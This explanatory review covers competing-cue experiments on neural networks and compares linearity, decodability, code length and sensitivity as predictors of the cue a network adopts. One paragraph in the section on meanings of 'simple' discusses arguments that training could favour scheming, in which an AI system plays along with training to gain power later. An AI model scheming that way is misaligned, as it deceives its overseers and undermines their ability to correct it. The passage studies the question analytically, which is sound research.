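# Competing-cue experiments and which measure of complexity predicts the cue a neural network adopts

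## How a competing-cue experiment works

A neural network learns to classify by adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels on the training examples. Often more than one feature of the input fits those labels. Suppose every training image shows either a red square, labelled 1, or a blue circle, labelled 0. A network can then label every training image correctly using either colour alone or shape alone. The two rules disagree on a red circle, which the colour rule labels 1 and the shape rule labels 0.

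A *cue* is any feature of the input that predicts the label in the training data. In a competing-cue experiment, the experimenter trains a network on data that two cues both fit, then records the network's outputs on inputs where the cues disagree. Usually one is the *intended cue*, which the designer wants the network to use, and the other is a *proxy cue*, which agrees with the intended cue in training but not everywhere. For example, if the designer wants a shape classifier but colour also predicts the label in training, colour is the proxy cue. Researchers want to predict which cue the network will adopt, and they usually guess the "simpler" one, but the accuracy of that guess depends on how they measure simplicity.

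This failure has a long history, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected many cases of it under one name. One was a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image. The network could have solved the task using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons moved.

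An ordinary test set cannot distinguish the three rules, because new images from the same source contain the same coincidence and all three rules classify them correctly. Only data that differ systematically from the training set can distinguish them. Geirhos and colleagues explained shortcuts by ease of learning, which they said depends on the architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser. Later researchers have tried to measure that ease.

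### The four cells

Two yes-or-no cues make four kinds of input. With shape as the intended cue and colour as the proxy, they look like this:

| Cell | Example | Correct label | Colour rule outputs | Shape rule outputs | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | red square | 1 | 1 | 1 | training and test |
| Neither cue | blue circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | training and test |
| Proxy only | red circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | test, sometimes a few in training |
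| Intended only | blue square | 1 | 0 | 1 | test |

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, divided their data this way and reported the error in each cell separately. Separate errors are useful because a network can learn something other than one of the two clean rules. For example, a network that outputs 1 only for things that are red *and* square is right about red circles and wrong about blue squares. A researcher who tested only red circles would conclude that it had learned the intended cue. A network that outputs 1 for anything red *or* square makes the opposite errors. Intended-only inputs can be hard to construct, as Lovering and colleagues found with English sentences, and they left that cell out of their language tests. Without it, a low error on proxy-only inputs is weaker evidence that a network learned the intended cue, because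 a network that requires both cues would also do well on those inputs.

Experimenters can also add one of the held-out combinations to the training set. A red circle labelled 0 is a *disambiguating example*, because colour no longer fits all the labels. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) uses such examples to test whether a learner settles on one cue at all. With the coloured shapes, the equivalent experiment would add blue squares labelled 1 to the training set and keep red circles for the test. A learner that looks for the smallest sufficient rule should now drop colour and output 0 for a red circle. A learner that relies on resemblance to stored examples should be as uncertain as before, because a blue square has neither the colour nor the shape of a red circle. The paper reports that standard neural networks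 lean towards resemblance, so "the cue the network adopted" often means the cue that dominates a mixture.

The design also works with more than two values per cue. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) arrange every combination of colour and shape in a grid and train only on the diagonal, where colour 1 always comes with shape 1, colour 2 with shape 2, and so on. They then test on the whole grid, scoring the outputs once against the colour labels and once against the shape labels. With three values per cue, a network that follows colour perfectly scores 100% on colour and 33.3% on shape, because the two sets of labels agree only on the diagonal. The grid can have more dimensions, such as size, and a single off-diagonal object can then be used to distinguish between three cues.

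### Predictivity, availability and reliance

In the red-square example, both cues fit every label. Real cues are rarely equally accurate, and a network might adopt one because it is right more often. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates two properties of a cue. *Predictivity* is the share of training examples on which the cue gives the right label. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract and use the cue, apart from how well it predicts. *Reliance* is how far a trained network's outputs follow a given cue.

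Their synthetic data let them set predictivity and availability independently. Each example starts from two hidden numbers, one per cue, and a cue's predictivity is the probability that the sign of its number matches the label. They made a cue more available by amplifying it, which scales up its contribution to the input, and less available by nesting it, which passes it through layers of random nonlinear transformation that the network must undo. When the intended cue was right 90% of the time and the proxy 85%, amplifying the proxy 64-fold was enough to make multilayer networks rely on it too much. In an image version, where each cue was the colour of an object, they amplified a cue by increasing its object's size in pixels. A standard image classifier again favoured the larger object, even when its colour was less predictive.

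Judging whether a network relies too much on the proxy requires a baseline, because when two cues each carry some independent information about the label, the best possible classifier uses both. Hermann and colleagues score a network's reliance from −1 (only the intended cue) to +1 (only the proxy), compute the same score for the statistically optimal classifier, and count only the difference between the two scores as bias.

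Hermann and colleagues introduce the term "availability" for whatever makes a model use a feature more than a purely statistical account would predict. If a researcher infers availability from the network's final choice, the claim that networks choose the more available cue is true by definition. It becomes a prediction only if the researcher measures availability independently of that choice, for example by the size of the object or a complexity score for each cue taken on its own. Linearity, decodability, description length and sensitivity are candidate measures.

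### Three ways to measure reliance

In a conflict test, the network classifies inputs whose cues indicate different labels, and researchers count how often it outputs each label. The best-known version combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, and researchers still dispute how to interpret it. They often report the result as the number of shape choices divided by the total number of shape and texture choices. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that identifies the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time gets the same score as one at 80% and 20%, although the first model barely uses either cue.

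A suppression experiment removes or weakens one cue and measures the drop in accuracy. For example, turning an image grey removes colour, and cutting it into patches and rearranging them destroys shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue for this method over forced conflict. But it is difficult to remove a cue cleanly. One of their better texture filters, when checked on 800 photographs, left about half of the texture signal in place and removed about a fifth of the shape signal. A network may also do badly on a suppressed image because the image looks unlike anything in its training data.

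Shuffling a cue keeps it in the images but breaks its link to the label. To shuffle colour, the experimenter randomly reassigns the test images' colours among them. In balanced data, about half the images keep their colour and half become red circles or blue squares, so a network that uses only colour drops to 50% accuracy, while one that uses only shape stays at 100%. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a network as depending exclusively on a cue if shuffling that cue reduces its accuracy to chance and shuffling everything else leaves its accuracy unchanged.

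These methods can give different results for the same network. For example, a network might compute the score 2 × colour + 1 × shape, where colour is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and shape is +1 for square and −1 for circle, and output 1 when the score is positive.

- On conflict images it follows colour every time.
- With colour suppressed, the shape term decides alone and accuracy stays at 100%.
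- With colour shuffled, accuracy falls to 50%.
- With shape shuffled, accuracy stays at 100%, but the scores move: some fall from 3 to 1.

A conflict test would show total reliance on colour and a suppression test would show none. Both results would be correct, because the tests measure different things. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) explains that conflict tests measure which cue dominates when the cues disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. Shah and colleagues compare the network's raw scores as well as its accuracy before and after shuffling because accuracy alone would miss the shape term, as the last item in the list shows.

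The better experiments use more than one method. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), for example, combines matched, conflicting and suppressed test images in a single protocol. If an experiment reports only a conflict test, its result is best read as a claim about which cue dominates.

### Four meanings of "simple"

The choice of measure also matters for some arguments about advanced AI. According to these arguments, training favours certain goals because they are simple, including goals that would lead to *scheming*, in which an AI system plays along with its training to gain power later. Several goals can fit the same training reward, just as colour and shape fit the same labels. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, finds that such discussions are often vague about which kind of simplicity is meant and how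 stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, would select for it. Carlsmith attributes to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger a notion of simplicity as the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that the weights implement. An argument based on this notion works only if code length predicts what trained networks do, because a goal may gain nothing from having short code if networks adopt cues based on some other property.

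*Linearity* concerns the boundary between the classes. Shah and colleagues define a cue's simplicity as the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that cue allows. One piece is enough if a straight line separates the classes, but if they alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four.

*Decodability* is how accurately a single linear layer can read a cue from a network's internal activations, the numbers its units produce in response to an input. To measure it, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, freeze the network and train the linear layer on those activations. This also works on an untrained network, so decodability can be measured before any competition between cues begins. Lovering and colleagues use a related measure, *extractability*, which is how quickly and accurately a pre-trained model learns to detect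 the cue.

*Description length* is the number of bits needed to state a rule in a fixed language. The ideal version is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the rule. No general procedure can calculate it, so researchers use stand-ins such as the two-part code, which counts the bits needed to state a model plus the bits needed to correct its predictions of the labels.

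The *sensitivity* of a function of bit strings at a given input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) averages this number over all inputs. A function that copies one bit has average sensitivity 1, and the majority of three bits has 1.5. Parity, which reports whether the number of ones is even or odd, changes with every flip, so its sensitivity on n bits is n, the maximum. Yet parity takes only one line of code, which suggests that these measures can rank the same rule very differently. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that sensitivity is hard to extend to the real-valued functions of deep learning.

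### Computing a prequential code length

The most widely used stand-in for description length in this field comes from treating learning as compression. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, describe it with a sender, Alice, who has the inputs and the labels, and a receiver, Bob, who has only the inputs. Both start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure. Alice encodes the first label using the network's prediction for it. Both then train on that example, Alice encodes the second label using the updated prediction, and so on. She never transmits any weights, because Bob can reproduce each training step himself. The total cost is the *prequential code length*:

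$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ (x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_{i-1},y_{i-1})\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label, and $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label after training on the earlier examples. A probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and a probability near 1 costs almost nothing. Suppose a network meets five examples of an easy cue and, in a separate run, five examples of a hard one:

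| Example | Easy cue: probability | Bits | Hard cue: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Total | | 1.79 | | 3.57 |

Guessing at random would cost 5 bits. The easy cue has the shorter code because the network's predictions improved sooner.

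Part of each total encodes the labels, and the rest describes the model. The label part is the number of bits the labels would take under the final predictions of the network trained on all five examples. If the network gives every label a probability of 0.95 in both runs, the labels take 0.37 bits. The remainder is 1.42 bits for the easy cue and 3.20 for the hard one. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this remainder the regret in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They prove that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. Earlier work had argued for this link only informally.

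Researchers retrain a large network at a few dataset sizes, rather than after every example, and encode the labels between those sizes in blocks. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) used this shortcut to compress the labels of a standard set of handwritten digits to 4.1 kilobits, about 2% of their original length. A difference that is small in accuracy can be large in code length. Voita and Titov trained classifiers to predict parts of speech from one layer of a language model, and then to predict tags that had been assigned to words at random. Accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the random ones, while the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits.

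To score a cue before it competes, an experimenter has to isolate it. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) shuffle every other feature in the training set, so that only one cue still predicts the label, and compute the code length on the shuffled set. A short code then means that the network learned the cue from few examples, so one could object that code length measures learning speed and gives little information about the length of any rule.

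## The case for linearity

According to the linearity account, a network that can classify its training examples by either of two cues will adopt the one whose decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces. The main evidence comes from experiments that Shah and colleagues published in 2020, in which networks used a single cue and ignored dozens of others that predicted the label just as well. Later researchers proved that some small networks must behave this way. They also found that the cue a network adopts can change with the activation function, the optimiser or the brightness of a single pixel, none of which changes the number of pieces each boundary needs.

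### Counting the pieces

Shah and colleagues built their synthetic datasets one coordinate at a time. In a *linear block*, positive examples get a random value between 0.1 and 1, and negative examples get one between −1 and −0.1. In a *k-slab block*, the classes alternate in k bands. A classifier needs a cut in each gap between neighbouring bands, so its boundary has k − 1 pieces (four for a 5-slab and six for a 7-slab).

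Each example has 50 such coordinates, and any one of them is enough to predict the label. One dataset combines a linear coordinate with 49 5-slabs, and another combines a 5-slab with 49 7-slabs. Shah and colleagues also rotated the data at random, which spread each cue across all 50 inputs, so the network had to find the cue's direction.

The dataset with 5-slabs and 7-slabs is the better test of the piece count. A linear coordinate not only has fewer pieces than a slab but also has a higher average for positive examples than for negative ones, so even a crude rule can use it to partly separate the classes. The slabs are symmetrical about zero, so both classes have the same average. Shah and colleagues also set the share of examples in each band so that both classes have the same variance. If a network prefers the 5-slab, neither the average nor the variance can be the reason.

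Shah and colleagues also made a more realistic version by joining pairs of images from two standard collections. The top half of each joined image is a handwritten digit from MNIST, and the bottom half is a small photograph from CIFAR-10. In one class a zero sits above a car, and in the other a one sits above a truck. They treated the digit as the simple cue by analogy with the linear block, but did not count pieces for either half.

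### Scrambling one cue at a time

They then shuffled cues in the test data and measured the AUC, a score for how well a network's outputs rank positive examples above negative ones. A perfect ranking scores 1.0 and a random one 0.5.

| Data | Simplest cue | Other cues | AUC, simplest cue scrambled | AUC, all others scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and 5-slabs | 1 linear coordinate | 49 5-slabs | about 0.5 | 1.0 |
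| 5-slab and 7-slabs | 1 5-slab | 49 7-slabs | about 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Digits and photographs | digit | vehicle | about 0.5 | 1.0 |

The synthetic results held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and the image results for four standard image classifiers. When given 249 complex cues and one simple cue, a network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the simple one. Even its raw scores barely changed when the experimenters scrambled everything except the simple cue.

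The networks could learn the complex cues. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate, networks of the same size reached 100% accuracy on the slabs with the same number of examples. One of the image classifiers could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when it had only the photographs.

They also made the linear coordinate less reliable, so that it predicted at most 95% of labels, and paired it with 7-slab coordinates that predicted all of them. For each network, they tried 180 combinations of training settings and kept the best. These networks scored about 95% on new data and used only the noisy linear coordinate, which is strong evidence against the idea that networks simply pick the most predictive cue.

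In another experiment, Shah and colleagues started from a network that classified perfectly using 7-slabs. They replaced a slab it was not using with a linear coordinate and resumed training. The network began to use the linear coordinate as well, perhaps because its loss was not yet zero. When they started from weights halfway between that network's and a random network's, training removed the dependence on the slabs altogether.

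### Proofs for small networks

Shah and colleagues proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and data with one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and many noise coordinates. After training, the weights on the linear coordinate are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate, where d is the number of coordinates.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended this to a much broader class of data. They began with a definition that does not require anyone to name the cues. Let P be a projection that keeps only a few directions of the input, and let P⊥ keep everything else. A network f depends on a low-dimensional projection if, for any two inputs,

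$$f\big(Px^{(1)} + P_\perp x^{(2)}\big) \approx f\big(x^{(1)}\big)$$

Combining the few directions from one input with the remaining directions from another gives the same output as the first input. The definition also requires that a new network trained only on the remaining directions can classify accurately, which shows that the original network ignored useful information.

Morwani and colleagues prove a theorem about data whose coordinates are independent given the label. Exactly one coordinate separates the classes with a single cut, and at least one other separates them, but only with a non-linear boundary. The network has one infinitely wide hidden layer and is trained in infinitesimally small steps from a starting point that lets the hidden units change substantially. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, every hidden unit ends up depending only on the linear coordinate,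 however many other coordinates there are.

The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Chizat and Bach that such training converges to the classifier with the largest *margin*, which is the smallest score the network gives to the correct side for a fixed total size of weights. Morwani and colleagues show that the network maximises this margin by putting all its weight on the linear coordinate. This is consistent with Shah and colleagues' complaint that their networks had small margins, because they measured how far an input must move before the network misclassifies it. A network that uses every cue has a larger margin by that measure.

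The theorem assumes that the linear coordinate is always at least 1 away from zero, on a scale where the other coordinates take values such as −1, 0 and 1. It therefore does not cover a linear cue that is small compared with the competing cues.

Morwani and colleagues also tested whether a network classifying real images relies on only a few dimensions of its input. They trained a small network on the 2,048 numbers that a large, frozen, pre-trained image network computes for each image. On a two-class dataset, the small network was 93% accurate. Its accuracy fell only to 90% when they kept the input's component along one direction and took the rest from another image, but it fell to chance when they swapped only that component. A second network, trained without that direction, learned a visibly less linear boundary, as the linearity account would predict.

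But a network can depend on few directions and still have a complex boundary. A network that classifies by a single 5-slab or a single 7-slab depends on just one direction. The two are therefore equivalent under Morwani and colleagues' definition, although the 5-slab is simpler by piece count.

Their theorem also requires a cue that one cut can separate. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, dropped this requirement for the early part of training. They proved that when a two-layer network starts from very small weights, the hidden units that come to matter line up with a few directions, and adding units does not increase the number of directions. These are the directions in which a single unit's output best matches the labels. Their result for the end of training covers only XOR-like data, where the label depends on whether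 two binary values differ, and it relies on an assumption they checked by simulation. The theory thus predicts which cue a network adopts from the match between one hidden unit and the labels, without using the number of pieces.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also repeated the digit-and-photograph experiment with all ten classes. When the halves disagreed, the network followed the digit about 99% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the network's last-layer activations still predicted the photograph's class with about 45% accuracy, compared with 10% for chance and about 90% for a network trained on photographs alone. A network can therefore retain considerable information about a cue that barely affects its outputs. Shah and colleagues had called their networks "completely invariant" to the complex cues, which is a fair description of the outputs but not necessarily of the activations.

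### When the preference changes and the count does not

The count gives the same score to every cue that a single cut can separate, but the direction of the cut also affects how easily a network learns the cue. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020) compared image networks on datasets that differed only in this direction. It found that each architecture learns some directions more easily than others, largely because of its pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values. According to *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021), researchers can use these directions to rank linearly separable tasks by difficulty.

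The activation function, which each unit applies to its summed input, matters too. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured the complexity of the functions that untrained networks with random weights compute. They used how rapidly the output varied and how well it compressed as measures, rather than counting pieces. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, computed simple functions at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh or sine activations, the functions became much more complex as the weights grew. Teney and colleagues concluded that a preference for simplicity comes from particular components, including ReLU, and is not a general property of neural networks.

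They then trained networks on images that paired a handwritten digit with a band of colour, both of which predicted the label. They varied the complexity of a network's starting functions by multiplying the input to each activation function by a constant. With tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, networks favoured colour when the constant was small, and accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate value. The images were the same throughout, so the piece counts of the two cues did not change.

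Shah and colleagues had also tried tanh and two variants of ReLU, and found no change. This is probably because tanh networks favour complex functions only when the inputs to their units are large.

In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues searched for activation functions that would steer a network towards a chosen cue. On combined digits and photographs, an ordinary ReLU network used only the digit, and its accuracy on the photograph was no better than chance. A learned activation function shifted the network towards the photograph. To find it, the experimenters had to specify the cue they wanted by scoring each candidate on images where only that cue predicted the label. With enough training, the networks went back to relying mainly on the simple cue. This supports Shah and colleagues on which cue networks tend to rely on after long training,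 but it also shows that the architecture affects how strongly and how soon a network relies on the digit.

Shah and colleagues also reported that the optimiser made no difference, but later work has revised this. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, a widely used alternative, rescales the steps so that weights with small gradients move almost as far as those with large ones. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved that, on a smoothed version of the slab data, gradient descent learns a straight boundary, while a simplified Adam learns a bent one that uses both cues.

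They also trained networks on images that paired a digit with a photograph. The digit matched the label 95% of the time and the photograph always matched it. They divided the test images into four groups by what each half showed. Accuracy on the worst group was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Adam weakened the preference for the digit, but the network still mostly followed the digit in that group, since it was wrong on 86% of the images. One training image in twenty was a disambiguating example, while the main experiments of Shah and colleagues had none, which may be why Shah and colleagues saw no effect of Adam.

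*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) contains the clearest counterexample to the piece count. The experimenters added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that depended on the digit. A linear classifier can identify the digit perfectly from the pixel but makes errors on the handwriting, so the piece count predicts that networks will rely on the pixel. Networks trained with SGD relied more on the handwritten digit, while those trained on the same images with Muon, a newer optimiser that gives equal size to the different components of each update, relied more on the pixel. SGD also did better on images without the pixel, but when the experimenters made the pixel brighter, Muon did better on them. Brightness changes the size of a cue but not the shape of its boundary, so the piece count cannot predict this reversal.

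The count is also hard to apply because it depends on how the input is represented. In a 3-slab, the negative examples lie near zero and the positive ones on either side, so a classifier needs two cuts. If the input also contained the absolute value of that coordinate, one cut would be enough. Every layer of a network transforms its input in this way, so a cue that needs many pieces in the pixels may need only one a few layers later. For a cue such as the shape of a car, which no single coordinate contains, there is no practical way to find the minimum number of pieces in the pixels. Hermann and Lampinen, who also set linear cues against XOR cues, measured decodability instead.

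## The case for decodability

A linear classifier may read some cues from an untrained network's activations almost perfectly and others no better than chance. According to the decodability account, the network will adopt the cue that is easiest to read, because that cue requires the least further learning. Unlike the number of straight pieces, decodability can be measured for cues such as shape and texture, and it can change with the network's activation function.

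### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen tested the account on Trifeature, a set of images they made. Each image shows one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours. The shape appears at a random position and angle. There are 100 versions of every combination, or 100,000 images in all.

The first step was to train linear classifiers to read each cue from the upper layers of untrained copies of two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50. In both networks, colour was the easiest cue to read, followed by shape and then texture. The linear classifiers identified colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and their accuracy for shape and texture was well above the 14% expected from guessing.

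They then trained networks on images in which two of the three cues predicted the label perfectly and the third was irrelevant. After training, colour was easier to decode than shape when both predicted the label, and shape was easier to decode than texture when both did. In some layers, the less decodable cue was harder to decode than before training, although it predicted every label.

The match between the two orders is suggestive, but a random ranking of three cues would produce it one time in six. Hermann and Lampinen also used decodability to measure the trained networks' preferences, so their experiment shows that the most decodable cue before training is also the most decodable one afterwards, but it does not show which cue the outputs follow.

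Their second task does test the outputs. Each input is a string of 32 bits. The first 16 contain a cue that a single linear layer can read. The other 16 contain an XOR cue, which depends on whether the first two of those 16 bits differ. The XOR cue matched the label 90% of the time throughout, while they varied the linear cue's predictivity from 50% to 100%. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples and measured its reliance on each cue using test data in which the other cue no longer predicted the label.

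When the linear cue was uninformative, the network learned and used the XOR cue. But by the time the linear cue was right 80% of the time, the network already preferred it to the more accurate XOR cue. This preference is a bias, because the best possible classifier follows the XOR cue whenever the two disagree. The cues make independent errors, so a cue that is right with probability p contributes evidence of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.20 for the XOR cue and 1.39 for the linear one.

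Decodability before training predicted this preference. A linear classifier could decode the linear cue from the untrained network about 75% of the time but could not decode the XOR cue at all. In runs where the linear cue was only 65% predictive, the network still learned it first, then relied on it less as it learned the XOR cue. So a large enough difference in predictivity can overcome a difference in decodability. But the task cannot distinguish decodability from linearity, because the linear cue also needs fewer straight pieces.

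### Extractability in language models

Lovering and colleagues wanted to explain why language models fine-tuned on a task often relied on crude surface cues, even though linear classifiers could read detailed grammatical information from the models' activations. They proposed that a model adopts the intended cue when it can extract that cue about as easily as the proxy. If the proxy is easier to extract, the model needs examples that distinguish the two, and it needs more of them as the gap in difficulty grows.

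They first tried this on artificial sequences of ten numbers, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. The classifier was a small LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time. The proxy cue was always the presence of the number 2. They tested four intended cues and measured the prequential code length of each on 200,000 examples.

| Intended cue | Code length (kilobits) |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 |
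| The first two numbers are equal | 175.74 |
| Any two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242.20 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 |

The proxy's code length was about 0.4 kilobits. When the intended cue was the presence of a 1, the network stopped making errors on proxy-only sequences once those sequences made up 0.1% of the training data. When the intended cue was that the first and last numbers match, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the training data contradicted the proxy.

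The main experiment used 20 training sets of English sentences, most of which paired a grammatical cue with a surface one. The model had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. For example, the intended cue might be that the verb agrees with its subject, and the proxy that the noun just before the verb is singular. Other proxies were the sentence's length, its tense and the presence of particular words.

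For each pair, Lovering and colleagues computed the relative extractability of the intended cue, MDL(s)/MDL(t), where s is the proxy, t is the intended cue, and MDL ("minimum description length") is their name for the prequential code length. A high ratio means the intended cue is comparatively easy to extract. They then fine-tuned each model with seven shares of proxy-only examples, from 0% to 50%, and recorded the lowest share at which it classified almost perfectly.

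The table gives the rank correlation between this share and each of three possible predictors. A correlation of −1 in the last column would mean that pairs with higher ratios always needed fewer proxy-only examples.

| Model | Intended cue's code length | Proxy's code length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 |
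| LSTM with pre-trained word vectors | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 |

When the ratio was high enough, the models adopted the intended cue without any disambiguating examples. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found a similar relationship when GPT-2 learned from rewards instead of labels.

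Part of this correlation may be built in. Without intended-only sentences, Lovering and colleagues measured the intended cue's code length by training a model to tell proxy-only sentences from sentences with both cues. Fine-tuning on proxy-only examples requires the model to make the same distinction, so it will tend to need few such examples when the intended cue has a short code, whatever makes it prefer one cue to another. But this overlap affects only the intended cue's code length, which is a poor predictor by itself. For RoBERTa and GPT-2, the proxy's code length predicts almost as well as the ratio does. At least for those two models, how easily they detect the proxy seems to matter more than how easily they detect the intended cue.

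### Why this MDL is not the length of a program

A rule that can be stated briefly can still have a large minimum description length by Lovering and colleagues' measure. In their artificial sequences, a program that checks whether the first and last numbers are equal fits on one line and is about as short as a program that looks for a 1. Yet the measured code for the first rule was more than a thousand times as long as the code for the second.

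The code for that rule was also longer than the uncompressed data. Sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels uncompressed takes 200 kilobits, while this code took almost 398. Lovering and colleagues traced the excess to overfitting. After training on the first small blocks of data, the network made confident predictions about the next block that were often wrong, and each confident mistake adds many bits to the code. With 50,000 possible numbers, the network probably saw most numbers repeated only a few times, so it had little chance to learn what "equal" means in general.

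The code length thus depends on how a particular network learns from limited data, so a different architecture could give a much shorter code for the same rule. These correlations therefore do not directly support the argument that networks prefer goals with short programs.

Extractability also differs from decodability, which Hermann and Lampinen measured on a frozen network. Lovering and colleagues measured extractability by letting every weight change while the model learned to detect the cue, so their measure is close to one of learning speed. A cue could have low decodability but high extractability if a few training steps were enough to make it decodable.

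### Strong and weak representations

When a linear classifier can decode two cues perfectly, both have a decodability of 100%, so the measure cannot rank them. A network may still favour one cue, because it may represent that cue much more strongly than the other.

Suppose a layer has two units. The first outputs 3 for red and −3 for blue, and the second outputs 1 for a square and −1 for a circle. A linear classifier can read either cue perfectly. Now train a linear output layer on red squares (label 1) and blue circles (label 0), starting from zero weights. Every training example pushes the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1, so they keep that ratio throughout training. If c is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and s is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, the output score is

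$$k(3 \cdot 3c + 1 \cdot s) = k(9c + s)$$

where k is a positive number that grows with training. For a red circle the score is 8k, so the network follows colour. The ratio of 9 to 1 is also the ratio of the two units' variances.

Trained networks contain gaps of this size. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two cues through separate outputs, so the cues did not compete. The easy cue was the value of one input bit, and the hard cue was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new data. But a follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy cue accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard cue for only about 5%.

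Lampinen and colleagues then trained new classifiers on such representations, using labels that both cues predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both cues about equally when the cues were unreliable, but much more on the easy one when the cues were highly predictive. This is probably because with noisy labels there is a best set of weights, which training can reach, whereas with nearly perfect cues many sets of weights do well, and the classifier keeps the ratio between the cues that it learned early in training.

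This result is some of the best evidence for the general idea behind the decodability account. The networks had already learned both cues, so the new classifiers did not have to build either one, yet they still favoured the cue that was more prominent in the representation. The result suggests that researchers should measure a cue's variance as well as its decodability.

Variance measured after training can be misleading, however. In image networks trained to report colour, texture and shape, Lampinen and colleagues found that plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. Residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly, even though they learned colour first and shape last. When each image contained three objects instead of one, the residual networks represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. In Hermann and Lampinen's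 experiment, colour beat shape in ResNet-50, a residual network. Someone who ranked the cues by their variance in the single-object residual networks would have predicted that shape would win.

### Information that a network holds but does not use

Hermann and Lampinen found that in the 32-bit task, the XOR cue could be decoded from the trained network only when the network was using it. A nonlinear decoder recovered it little better than a linear one. If that were true in general, researchers could tell which cue a network uses by checking which one they can decode.

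Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that a network can encode a cue that its predictions ignore. They trained networks on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder cue in the bottom half. When both halves matched the label on every training image, the networks relied entirely on the top digit and got 0% accuracy on the worst group of test images, in which the halves disagreed. But a linear classifier trained on the same networks' activations could read the harder cue with high accuracy when it was a second digit or an item of clothing, though it did much worse when the cue was a vehicle. If the top digit was wrong for even 1% of the training images, the classifier could read the vehicle too.

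The same thing happened with photographs of birds. In the training set, water birds always appeared against water and land birds against land. The network scored only 38.4% on the worst group when birds and backgrounds were mismatched, but 94% when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Unlike the joined-image networks, this network had first been trained on a large set of ordinary photographs, which may be where it learned to recognise birds.

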